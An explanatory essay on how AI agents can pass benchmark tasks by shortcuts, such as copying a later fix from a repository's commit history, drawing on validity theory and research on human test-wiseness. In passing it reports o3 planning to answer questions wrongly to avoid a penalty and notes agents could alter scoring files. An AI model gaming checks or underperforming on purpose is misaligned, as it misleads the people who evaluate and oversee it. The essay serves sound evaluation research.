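# Shortcut success in agentic tasks and what it shows about the intended capability

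## What a passed task is taken to show

Shortcut success occurs when an AI agent passes a test task in a way that does not require the skill the task's designers wanted to test. The agent may guess the answer, look it up, or exploit a flaw in the task. If the score depends only on the final result, that agent gets the same credit as one that used the skill. Researchers in educational measurement have studied the same problem in human examinees for decades. They call the skill a score should reflect the "construct" or, more plainly, the intended capability.

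### Agents, scaffolds and outcome checks

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a goal, calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and chooses its next step. The software that runs this loop, called the scaffold or agent harness, passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, and manages how much of the earlier work the model can still read. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together, and the scaffold can have a large effect on the score. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Qwen 3.6-flash, 350 programming tasks in different scaffolds. It solved 38.5% in one and 62.8% in another. Attributing a score to the model alone is therefore already an inference.

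A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring rule, which developers use to compare agents. A run is one attempt at one task. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, visible reasoning, actions and the observations it received. Process evidence is anything in the trajectory that bears on how the agent reached the result. The outcome is the state in which the run leaves the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write at the end of its run that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

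An outcome check tests only the end result. It may run a program's tests, compare the final database with the correct one, or match an answer against a known answer. These checks are fast, inexpensive and reproducible, and they do not depend on the agent's account of its success. They also leave the agent free to choose its method, which is an advantage when many methods are good, but the score does not show which method the agent chose.

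### Two agents repair a bug

Bug repair is one of the most common tests for agents. In the benchmark SWE-bench and its descendants, each task comes from a real bug in open-source software that programmers have since fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the agent receives the code as it stood before the fix, along with the written bug report, and has to produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). A scoring program then applies the patch and runs the tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent sees neither the programmers' own patch nor the tests that came with it.

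An agent should not be able to see the existing fix for the task it is given. A software project is usually stored in a repository, which keeps the files and a history of every saved change, or commit. Zheng and colleagues found that some task environments still contained commits made after the task's starting point, so an agent could inspect the later fix. They removed these commits before their own evaluation and, for a similar reason, blocked internet access during the runs.

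Suppose two agents work on such a task in an environment that nobody has cleaned. The program crashes when a user enters 29 February. The instructions ask for a repair, forbid internet access and changes to the test files, and do not mention the commit history. One agent reproduces the crash, traces it to a faulty leap-year rule, rewrites the rule and tries several other dates. The other agent lists the commits, finds a later one whose title mentions the crash, and copies its changes into the code. Both patches pass all the hidden tests, so both agents score one out of one.

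The intended capability here is finding and repairing a fault in unfamiliar code, given a description of what goes wrong. The diagnosing agent used this capability, while the copying agent took a shortcut that the readable history made possible. A feature of the task or its surroundings that makes a shortcut possible, such as this history, is a task artifact.

### Three claims from one pass

People use a pass like this to support at least three different statements:

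- The completion claim: the agent completed this task, so the bug is gone.
- The capability claim: the agent has the intended capability, so it can diagnose and repair faults.
- The use claim: the agent will do well in real use, on the bugs that a working team gives it.

For the copying agent, the completion claim is true. Its patch is the project's own repair, and a user who enters 29 February will no longer see a crash. The run does not support the capability claim, because the agent never had to work out what was wrong. The use claim is even weaker, because a team would want an agent for new bugs, and the repository would contain no later fix for it to copy.

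The diagnosing agent's pass is better evidence, but it does not settle the use claim either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested this step directly in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, to review patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, along with the original human solutions. It also removed leftover debugging files by hand, so that the agents would not be marked down for clutter they had not been told to clear away. The maintainers would still have rejected many of the patches that passed the tests. A patch can therefore pass without being good enough to adopt, even when the agent has taken no shortcut.

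Maintainer review still doesn't show that an agent has the intended capability. A reviewer who sees only the patch would have little reason to reject the copying agent's work, because it matches the change the project adopted.

### Validity as a property of the claim

The dominant view in educational measurement is that validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score, is a property of the conclusion and its use. The same score on a bug-repair benchmark may support one claim well and another hardly at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether the benchmark itself is valid. The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view into a working method, in which more ambitious claims need more support. Whoever wants to use a score first writes out the argument that leads from the observed performance to the claim, including the assumptions at each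 step, and then looks for evidence for and against those assumptions.

Kane's argument typically has four steps. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists them as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. In the bug-repair case, the steps are as follows.

1. Scoring takes the evaluator from the patch to the verdict "pass". It assumes that the tests detect a bad repair and accept a good one.
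2. Generalisation leads from this pass to the agent's performance on similar tasks under test conditions. One run is thin evidence for that, because agents vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the arithmetic: an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.
3. Extrapolation goes from test conditions to real work, the step that METR's maintainers examined.
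4. Implications cover the decision at the end, for instance to let the agent change a company's code without review. Even an accurate forecast of performance does not show that this decision is wise.

Claiming a capability requires a further step, from performance to the construct. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call this step conceptualisation in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which adapts Kane's approach to machine learning. In their case study of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled pictures, it is the move from good scores on the benchmark to progress in image classification more generally. They add that if the evidence only partly supports an assumption, the claim should be narrowed to fit the evidence and re-examined. For an agent that had access to the history during its run, the narrower claim might be "can produce a working patch when a later fix is available".

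That smaller claim also shows why collecting more passes may not help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's problem that any set of observations fits several general descriptions equally well, and these differ only on cases nobody has observed yet. "Repairs bugs" and "produces a patch when the fix is in the history" both fit every pass in an uncleaned environment, and would also fit a thousand more from the same environment. One run with the history removed could distinguish them if the agent's success rate depends on the history, though in practice an evaluator would want many such runs.

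Reynolds focuses mainly on how the steps join. Kane had already insisted that strong evidence at one step does not make up for weakness at another. Reynolds adds that separately sound studies may not form a chain, because one study ends with a different system, population or outcome than the next begins with. For example, a benchmark of a bare model and a field trial of a product with human review may have no bearing on each other, even if both concern "coding". METR's study does well by this standard, at least for its own question, because the maintainers reviewed patches from runs on the benchmark itself.

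On a rival account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence account, validity is a feature of the measuring instrument or its results rather than of the argument. A test is valid if, for example, the attribute in question causes the differences in scores. They regard the two accounts as complementary, one about what validity is and the other about how to establish it. Both accounts lead to the same conclusion about the two agents, because the ability to diagnose a fault did not cause the copying agent's pass, and an argument that assumes it did has a false premise.

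### When a pass and the capability come apart

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, translate these concerns into terms that a benchmark's builders can act on. They studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. Outcome validity requires that the check report a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. Together they form a line:

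agent has the capability ⇔ agent solves the task ⇔ check reports a pass

If both equivalences hold, an evaluator can read the capability straight off the result. Each of them can fail in two directions, however.

Outcome validity can fail because the check accepts bad work. Tests for a bug fix cover a limited number of situations, and a wrong patch may behave correctly in all of them. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed without a correct patch on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tests people had checked by hand. Scores near the top of the leaderboard are close together, so even a few wrong passes can change the ranking, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions were incorrect.

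The same condition also fails when the check rejects good work. Anthropic describes tasks that told the agent to write a script without saying where to put it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. Zheng and colleagues found a much larger effect of this type. With a minimal connection between scaffold and benchmark, the scoring program could not apply 69.1% of the patches, and the agent scored 19.3%. With a full connection, the same model scored 71.2%. Most of the difference presumably had nothing to do with skill at repairing bugs. Anthropic also describes a less clear-cut case, a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the evaluation as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer. Whether that run solved the task depends on whether the task was to serve the customer or to apply the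 policy as its author understood it.

Task validity is the link between solving a task and having the capability it is meant to test. A task is invalid if a capable agent cannot solve it, for instance because a simulated website limits how many requests the agent may send. Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the agent when a strong model fails every one of many attempts. A task is also invalid if an agent can pass it through a shortcut without having the capability. Even simple shortcuts can work, and on one customer-service benchmark an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven.

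Taken literally, the two conditions are too strict for any real benchmark, because capability comes in degrees and capable agents sometimes make mistakes. Interpreting passes also doesn't require a full equivalence between success and capability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states the weaker requirement that a high score supports a capability claim only as long as success still requires the capability. Whether capable agents succeed matters for interpreting failures.

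In the bug-repair example, outcome validity holds because the tests reported a pass and the bug was gone. Task validity fails because an agent with access to the history could solve the task without being able to diagnose anything. Better tests would not have caught this, since a copy of the official fix passes any test that the official fix passes. The builders could remove the later commits, as Zheng and colleagues did, or examine how each agent arrived at its patch. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* draws a corresponding distinction between scoring and verification, and the example has only scoring. Scoring assigns the credit, while verification supplies evidence that the agent earned it in a way that fits the capability claim.

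The gap also disadvantages the diagnosing agent. An evaluator who sees only that both agents scored one out of one, and who knows that the agents could read the fix, has no grounds for crediting either with diagnosis. The trajectories would provide those grounds, because one contains a reproduced crash and a search through the date-handling code, while the other contains a list of commits and a copied change. But they would not show whether the copying agent could have found the faulty rule unaided, since it may have copied the fix simply because that was quicker.

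## Test-wiseness in human examinees

Students also find right answers in ways their examiners did not intend. In 1951 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike noted that some people do well on many different tests, particularly badly made ones, because they judge shrewdly when to guess and have "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues". The most widely quoted definition of this skill, called test-wiseness, comes from Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965), who defined it as a person's capacity to get a high score by using the features and format of a test or of the test-taking situation. They added that this capacity is logically independent of knowledge of the subject. *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) reviews their work and the research that followed it.

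### Six kinds of strategy

Millman, Bishop and Ebel also drew up a taxonomy of test-wise strategies, on which later researchers based their own tests. Some of the strategies, such as time use, error avoidance, guessing and deduction, work on any test. Others, such as reading the examiner's intent and using cues, depend on some familiarity with a particular examiner or type of test.

| Strategy | What a test-wise examinee does | Effect on the score |
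|---|---|---|
| Time use | Skips items that resist a quick answer and comes back to them | Avoids losing points |
| Error avoidance | Reads the directions closely and checks every answer | Avoids losing points |
| Guessing | Guesses whenever the scoring rule makes it worthwhile | Gains points |
| Deduction | Rules out options, or finds the answer in another item | Gains points |
| Reading intent | Answers at the level of sophistication that the examiner expects | Avoids losing points |
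| Cue use | Notices, for instance, that this examiner's right answers tend to be the longest | Gains points |

The last column matters for validity. A student who knows the material but runs out of time gets a score that is too low, and better time use corrects it. Guessing, deduction and cue use can earn students credit for answers they did not know.

### An item that gives itself away

A test that Allan wrote in 1992 for learners of English contains good examples of deduction. Tsuchihira (2008), in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores*, reprints several of its items. One of them asks why soldiers easily frightened the Karamajong tribesmen. The options are that the tribesmen were:

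- (a) not warlike
- (b) non-aggressive
- (c) peace-loving
- (d) unarmed

An examinee who has never heard of the Karamajong can work this out. The first three options mean almost the same thing, so if one were right, the others would be too. The item has only one right answer, so it must be "unarmed". In a later item about the same tribesmen, one option is that soldiers threatened them. Anyone who remembers the wording of the earlier item can pick that option without knowing anything else.

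The examinee does need enough English to see that three of the options are synonyms. That knowledge is part of the intended capability on an English test, though it would have little to do with the capability measured by a history test. When Allan tested 51 first-year college students in Hong Kong, his items with similar options had an internal consistency of only 0.19, where a value near 1 would mean that the items ranked people in much the same way. According to Yang, Allan thought that some of the students knew too little English to recognise the synonyms. Even a cue that seems unrelated to the subject may require some of the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

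### Measuring the trait

Researchers usually measure test-wiseness with questions on subjects that hardly anyone knows, each containing a planted cue to the answer. Gibb built the first full test of this kind in 1964. It had 70 multiple-choice items on obscure history, ten for each of seven cues, including absurd options, grammatical slips, overlong correct answers and items that gave away the answer to another item. Gibb gave it to 193 college students, 101 of whom had been trained in test-wiseness. The trained group scored significantly higher than the other 92 students. Its scores also had higher internal consistency (0.90 against 0.72), perhaps because the training made students use the cues more systematically.

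Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, made a similar test with medical content. Each of its two forms had 24 items, four for each of six cues. A group of 39 entering medical students averaged 64.1% on one form and 65.7% on the other. Their scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68, so a student's score on one was a fair guide to the other, at least in this small group. The medical content complicates the results because some students may have known some of the answers.

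Test-wiseness also seems to last. In *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974) tested 539 students in grades 5 to 11 twice, two years apart, on four types of cue. Scores rose significantly in four of the five comparisons, and they concluded that test-wiseness was a stable characteristic over these grades. They found no sign that it developed differently in boys and girls. In Yang's account of this research, most of the growth came by grade 8, but large differences between individuals persisted into high school.

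It's less clear that using all these cues depends on a single trait. Diamond and Evans compared five types of cue in 1972 and found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.33 between them. A student who spots grammatical slips may be no better than others at noticing overlong answers. Nguyen (2003), in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, found that researchers had defined test-wiseness as a product of flawed tests, as a trait of the person, or as a combination of the two. The combined view fits the evidence best, because students can only use cues that the test contains, and many miss them.

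Yang examined whether real examinations contain enough cues to matter, which tests with planted cues do not show. The study used a practice version of the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which universities use in admissions. Yang counted an item as susceptible to test-wiseness only if two judges agreed that it was and an analysis of 390 Chinese candidates' answers supported them. Between 48% and 64% of the listening and reading items met this standard. The candidates did significantly better on these items than on the others, though these items may also have been easier for other reasons.

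Yang then interviewed 40 of the candidates, 23 of them test-wise and 17 not, and asked them to think aloud as they answered selected items. The test-wise students got more of the susceptible TOEFL items right, and they looked for cues more persistently and used them more logically. But they also knew more about the subject matter of the items. Their advantage therefore came from both cue use and knowledge, and the interviews could not fully separate the two.

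### Reading tests without the passages

A more direct way to find out whether a test requires a skill is to remove the material that the skill is meant to be used on. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) did this in two experiments with 197 college students, reported in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*. The students answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, without the passages, and scored well above chance. Those who did well also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard in the normal test too. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the reading task depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

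A 1991 editorial in the Roanoke Times, *Reading Part/ Guessers May Do OK on SAT Test*, gives some of Katz's figures. Students without the passages got 38% of the questions right on the SAT of the time and 43% on the revised version planned for 1994. Blind guessing would have yielded 20% on either. A follow-up study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, again found scores far above chance on two forms of the revised test and classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

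The test's defenders did not deny that students could do this. Lawrence Hecht, a senior scientist at the College Board, which runs the SAT, replied that reading comprehension is a broad skill that includes drawing meaning from the questions and answers as well as the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993) provided some evidence for this view in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave the questions without the passages to verbally able students in eight secondary schools, then asked how the students had chosen their answers. Most often, the students had looked for answers consistent with the other questions, or had reconstructed the main theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions. These strategies also worked better than the many others, most of which had less to do with reading.

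The passages still helped. According to Education Week (1994), Powers and Wilson compared 350 high-school juniors who worked without the passages with 10,000 students who had taken the new test with them, and the share of correct answers differed by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. If the juniors were more able than the larger group, the comparison understates how much the passages helped.

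In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) went further in defending the test. They found that the more questions a passage had, the more of them students could guess without it, because each question supplied some information about the missing text. They argued that the same questions are hard with or without the passage because students look for a coherent theme in both conditions, so the resemblance does not show that readers ignore the passage. Their earlier analysis compared 46 features of the passages with 19 features of the questions. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's side, the passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features accounted for little.

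Freedle and Kostin make a good case that the reading test measures something relevant to reading. But their argument doesn't show that a student who answers a question correctly has understood the passage, since many students answered correctly without being given the passage. For an admissions office, a correct answer reached by reconstructing a missing theme may be fair evidence of how well an applicant reasons with written English, but it is much weaker evidence that the applicant can follow a difficult text they have read.

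### Partial knowledge

The dispute over the SAT also casts doubt on the claim that test-wiseness is independent of subject knowledge. Thorndike regarded test-wiseness mostly as a source of invalid differences between scores. Rogers and Bateson, whose 1991 work Yang uses as a framework, found that using many cues effectively depends on partial knowledge. To rule out two absurd options, a student has to know enough to see that they are absurd. Millman, Bishop and Ebel had earlier said something similar about deduction and most cue use. Yang takes their claim of independence to mean that the strategies can be applied in any subject.

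Rogers and Bateson divided the number of correct answers into four parts:

X<sub>total</sub> = X<sub>knowledge</sub> + X<sub>random</sub> + X<sub>test-wise</sub> + X<sub>educated</sub>

Some of a student's correct answers are ones the student knew, and these are the ones the examiner wanted to count. The others are answers the student worked out from cues, lucky random guesses, and lucky guesses made after eliminating some of the options. Suppose two students each get 30 of 40 items right. One knew 28 answers and guessed two at random. The other knew 18, worked out six from cues, and guessed six more after eliminating some options. Only the first student's score is close to the number of answers the student knew.

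The formula does not determine how much credit an educated guess deserves. Someone who can eliminate three of four options knows more than someone who can eliminate none, and a score that ignored this would lose information. But two people with the same partial knowledge can get different scores if only one of them knows how to exploit it, and that difference is a nuisance even when the reasoning is sound.

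### Teaching test-wiseness

Students can learn at least some of these strategies. Gibb's trained group did, and the nursing and medical students who were taught test-taking made significant gains on Harvill's instrument. In 1982, Smith taught high-school students a subtler strategy, which works because examiners tend to make wrong options plausible by giving each one something in common with the right answer. One of Smith's items had the options "before breakfast", "with meals", "on a full stomach" and "before going to bed". Two are times of day, and three concern food. Only "before breakfast" is in both groups, so a student could pick the right answer without reading the question. Smith's trained students scored significantly higher on a verbal SAT subtest than students who had learned other test-taking skills.

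Evidence from commercial and school coaching is harder to interpret, because coaches usually teach the subject as well as the test. FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002), compiled by an advocacy group critical of the test, summarises a 1990 review by Becker, which found that coaching generally raised scores. The review also found much smaller effects in published studies sponsored by Educational Testing Service, the SAT's developer, even when other design features were the same. Students who pay for coaching may also differ from those who don't. *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) drew on a national survey of more than 4,000 test-takers, about 500 of them coached, and its estimates varied somewhat with the method of analysis.

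Teaching students strategies that raise scores without improving the intended skill can undermine a test's validity, as the National Research Council explains in *Tests as Measurements* (1999). However, teaching students what the test looks like can make scores more valid if unfamiliarity or anxiety had been lowering their scores. For example, a student who knows algebra may lose marks because the answer sheet is confusing.

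In a 1966 study that Yang also reviews, Millman and Setijadi compared American and Indonesian students on three types of algebra item. The Indonesian students had never taken multiple-choice tests. The Americans had an advantage on the multiple-choice items even after the researchers had shown the Indonesians how to mark their answers. A short introduction may therefore not be enough to remove this kind of disadvantage, though prior experience may not explain the whole difference.

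Fairness is another argument for teaching test-wiseness widely. FairTest cites a 1987 programme in which low-income urban students used preparation software and gained an average of 91 points on the SAT. Its author, Coffin, presented this as a way to address inequity. Some of that gain may have come from learning the subject or retaking the test. But if some students already know the strategies, teaching them to everyone else could make scores easier to compare, though it would not make items that contain cues to the answer better measures of the subject.

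### Language models that see only the options

Language models can also answer many multiple-choice items without the question. Around 2018, researchers showed that models could often classify the relationship between two sentences after seeing only one of them. In 2024, models given only the options from three question sets beat the baseline of always picking the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran the same kind of test on 12 more capable models, all of which scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of grade-school science questions. The models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they chose, included some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried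 to reconstruct the question, much like the students without passages. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small model trained on the options alone got 83% right on a two-option version of the TruthfulQA benchmark, where chance is 50%. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Ovcharov used 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% correctly without the questions. The options in these items are complete legal statements, so a model can look for the one that sounds most like real law. Models scored at chance on another legal benchmark, whose options were mostly pointers such as "i and iii" to statements in the question.

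### From a fixed paper to an agent's environment

The agent that copied a later fix from the commit history was test-wise by the 1965 definition, because it used a feature of the testing situation to get a high score. Like the students who used cues, it also needed some relevant knowledge, such as how to read a commit history and apply a change.

Developers often give agents a kind of coaching by training them on large numbers of automatically scored tasks and reinforcing the behaviour that scores well. If a shortcut passes the check, this training can strengthen it even if nobody meant to teach it. An agent can make many thousands of attempts, compared with the few dozen practice papers a student may take. Familiarity with the format can be harmless for both, for instance if an agent only learns where to save its answer.

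But the human findings on stability do not apply well to models, because a new model can replace the old one within months. Ovcharov removed the examination items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could repeatedly answer without seeing the question, which left 8,128. On these, Haiku's options-only score fell to 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, still scored 51.5%. A stronger model may therefore be able to exploit a test that another model no longer can.

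The analogy is weakest on what the test-taker can do. Someone sitting a written examination reads cues in a fixed paper, and Millman, Bishop and Ebel could list the main types on two pages. An agent may be able to search the web for the answer, run code to learn how the scoring works, or change the files that the scoring program reads. Their taxonomy includes no strategy that alters the test. A student who obtained or changed the answer key would be cheating, which most teachers would not call test-wiseness.

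An agent can also gain more from a shortcut than an examinee can, because the shortcut can supply the entire answer, while multiple-choice cues mostly help an examinee choose among answers already on the page. Students without the SAT passages did better than chance but got most of the questions wrong. An agent that finds the official fix can get full credit for a bug it otherwise had no chance of repairing.

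The National Research Council suggests asking a sample of students to think aloud during test development, to check that an item meant to test problem solving does not merely elicit a memorised solution. Yang could do this with only 40 of the 390 candidates, and they might have left out part of their thinking. An agent's visible reasoning may also be incomplete, but an evaluator who keeps the trajectories can check the actions behind every pass, including passes that nobody had reason to suspect at the time.

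## Construct-irrelevant variance

Test-wiseness and other factors can raise or lower a score while the intended capability stays the same. Researchers in educational measurement call the resulting systematic differences in scores construct-irrelevant variance. They treat it as one of two main threats to validity. The other is that a test leaves out part of what it should cover.

### Too broad or too narrow

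The standard account of both threats comes from *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) by Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service. Messick calls a test too narrow if it omits important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation) and too broad if its scores also reflect other skills, or habits such as a readiness to guess (construct-irrelevant variance). He thought both threats operate in every assessment, so the same test can miss part of a skill while rewarding something unrelated to it.

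The benchmark τ-bench Airline has both problems. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. Real customers often try to talk staff into exceptions, and so do some of the simulated ones, but the overall score doesn't separate giving in from other mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 tasks in which the customer was told to push for a breach of policy, and counts how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The paper presents this as a problem of transfer to real use. It is also underrepresentation if the intended capability includes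 keeping to the policy under pressure.

### Easiness and difficulty

Messick divides construct-irrelevant variance into two kinds. Irrelevant easiness makes some people's scores too high. Test-wise examinees can exploit clues in the format, or the material may be familiar, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test has already practised the piece. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge demands a lot of reading and so underestimates what poor readers know.

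Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is used to support. Messick notes that the reading demands of a subject-knowledge test would be appropriate if the score were only meant to predict performance in a job that required both reading and subject knowledge. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers included it in a broader construct they called mathematical power. Messick considered disputes over what is irrelevant especially likely for tests of complex performance, which draw on several processes at once. Most agent benchmarks are tests of this kind.

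### Systematic and random error

An agent's score also varies by chance from run to run. This random error tends to average out over many runs, whereas systematic error keeps shifting scores in the same direction. *Construct-Irrelevant Variance in High-Stakes Testing* (Haladyna and Downing, 2004) identifies construct-irrelevant variance with systematic error, and distinguishes error shared by a whole group from error specific to one person. For example, a harsh marker lowers the scores of everyone in a class, while severe test anxiety may lower only one student's.

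Both types of error occur with agents. If a scaffold lacks a software package that many tasks need, every model tested in it is likely to lose points. Other errors are peculiar to one model. In a test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

An agent's score can then be written as a sum:

X = C + S + E

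X is the observed score, C is the share of tasks the agent can solve with the intended capability, S is the systematic error and E is the random error. S has a part that the whole group shares and a part of the agent's own. When an evaluator compares agents 1 and 2 from the same group, the shared part cancels:

X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub> = (C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>2</sub>) + (S<sub>own,1</sub> − S<sub>own,2</sub>) + (E<sub>1</sub> − E<sub>2</sub>)

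An error of the same size for every agent produces no variance among them. But it still makes every score wrong, and it creates score differences between these agents and others tested elsewhere.

### Three agents

Suppose agents A and B can each solve half the tasks in a benchmark. On the other half, A succeeds by a shortcut 10% of the time and B 60%. Agent C can solve 60% of the tasks and, like A, succeeds by a shortcut on 10% of the rest. An agent that can solve a share c of the tasks and passes a share r of the rest by a shortcut has an expected score of c + (1 − c)r.

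| Agent | Tasks it can solve | Shortcut success on the rest | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 64% |

A and C have the same shortcut rate, so the benchmark correctly ranks C ahead of A, although both scores overstate the share of such tasks the agents can really solve. Shortcuts inflate B's score more, which causes a more serious error because it makes the ranking wrong too. B scores 25 points more than A, which is equally skilled, and 16 points more than C, which is more skilled.

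Even an equal shortcut rate narrows the gap between agents' scores, because a weaker agent has more unsolved tasks on which a shortcut can help. The true difference between A and C is ten points, but their scores are nine points apart. If both succeeded by shortcuts on 60% of their remaining tasks, they would score 80% and 84%. C would still be ahead in expectation, but random error could more easily hide its lead.

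### What more runs and tasks can fix

More runs reduce E but do not change S. With 100 independent runs on randomly drawn tasks, the standard error of B's score is four percentage points. With 10,000, it falls to 0.4 points, but the score still settles around 80%, even though B can solve only 50% of the tasks. More runs also make the wrong ranking more likely. B would outscore C in nearly 90% of comparisons with 25 runs each, and in more than 99% with 100 runs each.

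Adding tasks doesn't help if they allow the same shortcuts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that flawed tasks and graders change the expected score, so running more tasks or more agents can't remove the error. It also found that rankings hold up better than absolute scores when evaluators use only some of a benchmark's tasks. Across eight benchmarks, the best method of selecting tasks ordered 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even under the least favourable of five test protocols. But "correctly" here means in the same order as the existing leaderboard, so if shortcuts put one agent above another there, a selection that reproduced that order would count as a success.

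Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied a related problem, how scaffolds affect model rankings, using 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. A scaffold can change the order of models only if it helps some more than others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small example, in which GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one scaffold and finished last of three models in another. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, though this is a difference of only four tasks, since each combination of model and scaffold was tested on 15.

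Hardy and colleagues express the reliability of a ranking as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark approaches

V<sub>model</sub> / (V<sub>model</sub> + V<sub>fit</sub> / n)

where V<sub>model</sub> is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V<sub>fit</sub> is the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks there are. In the data, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have improved the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

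For someone choosing a finished product, though, the score should also reflect how well the model and scaffold fit together. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed model-scaffold combinations, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves.

Their method might not detect B's advantage. It counts any difference between models that persists across tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks as signal, and a model that takes shortcuts everywhere would show such a difference. As the National Research Council explains, reliability establishes that a test measures something consistently, while validity concerns what it measures. A consistent nuisance factor can even make a test look more reliable. *Psychometrics in experimental psychology* gives the example of a language test that also depends on motivation. More motivated people score higher on it, as they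 would on a mathematics test, so part of the stable difference between people's scores has nothing to do with language.

### Flawed questions in medical examinations

*The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005) measured irrelevant difficulty in four examinations for first- and second-year medical students. Three judges who had not seen the results classified 100 of the 219 questions as flawed. One flawed question asked which effect of a drug would not occur, then offered "all of the above" as an option.

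On the worst affected examination, students averaged 73% on the sound questions and 58% on the flawed ones. About 85% would have passed on the sound questions alone, and 50% on the flawed ones alone. On another examination, the two sets were equally hard. Across all four examinations, students passed the sound questions but failed the flawed ones in 102 of 749 results, and did the reverse in 30. Some of these reversals would have happened by chance, and the two sets also differed in length and sometimes in passing score, but the imbalance is hard to explain by chance alone.

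The usual statistics did little to reveal the problem. In three of the four examinations, the flawed questions were more reliable than the sound ones after adjusting for length. Downing therefore correlated students' scores on the two sets. If both measured the same knowledge, the correlation should be almost perfect after correcting for random error. On the worst examination, the corrected correlation was 0.77. Its square is 0.59, so an estimated 41% of the variance was construct-irrelevant. The median estimate across the four examinations was about 20%.

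### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-bench Airline, using runs by 13 models in the same simple scaffold. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read the records of failed runs and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty:

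- In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. In one of these tasks, the customer confused the direction of a flight.
- In eight, there was an error in the database, the tools or the grading. In one case, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

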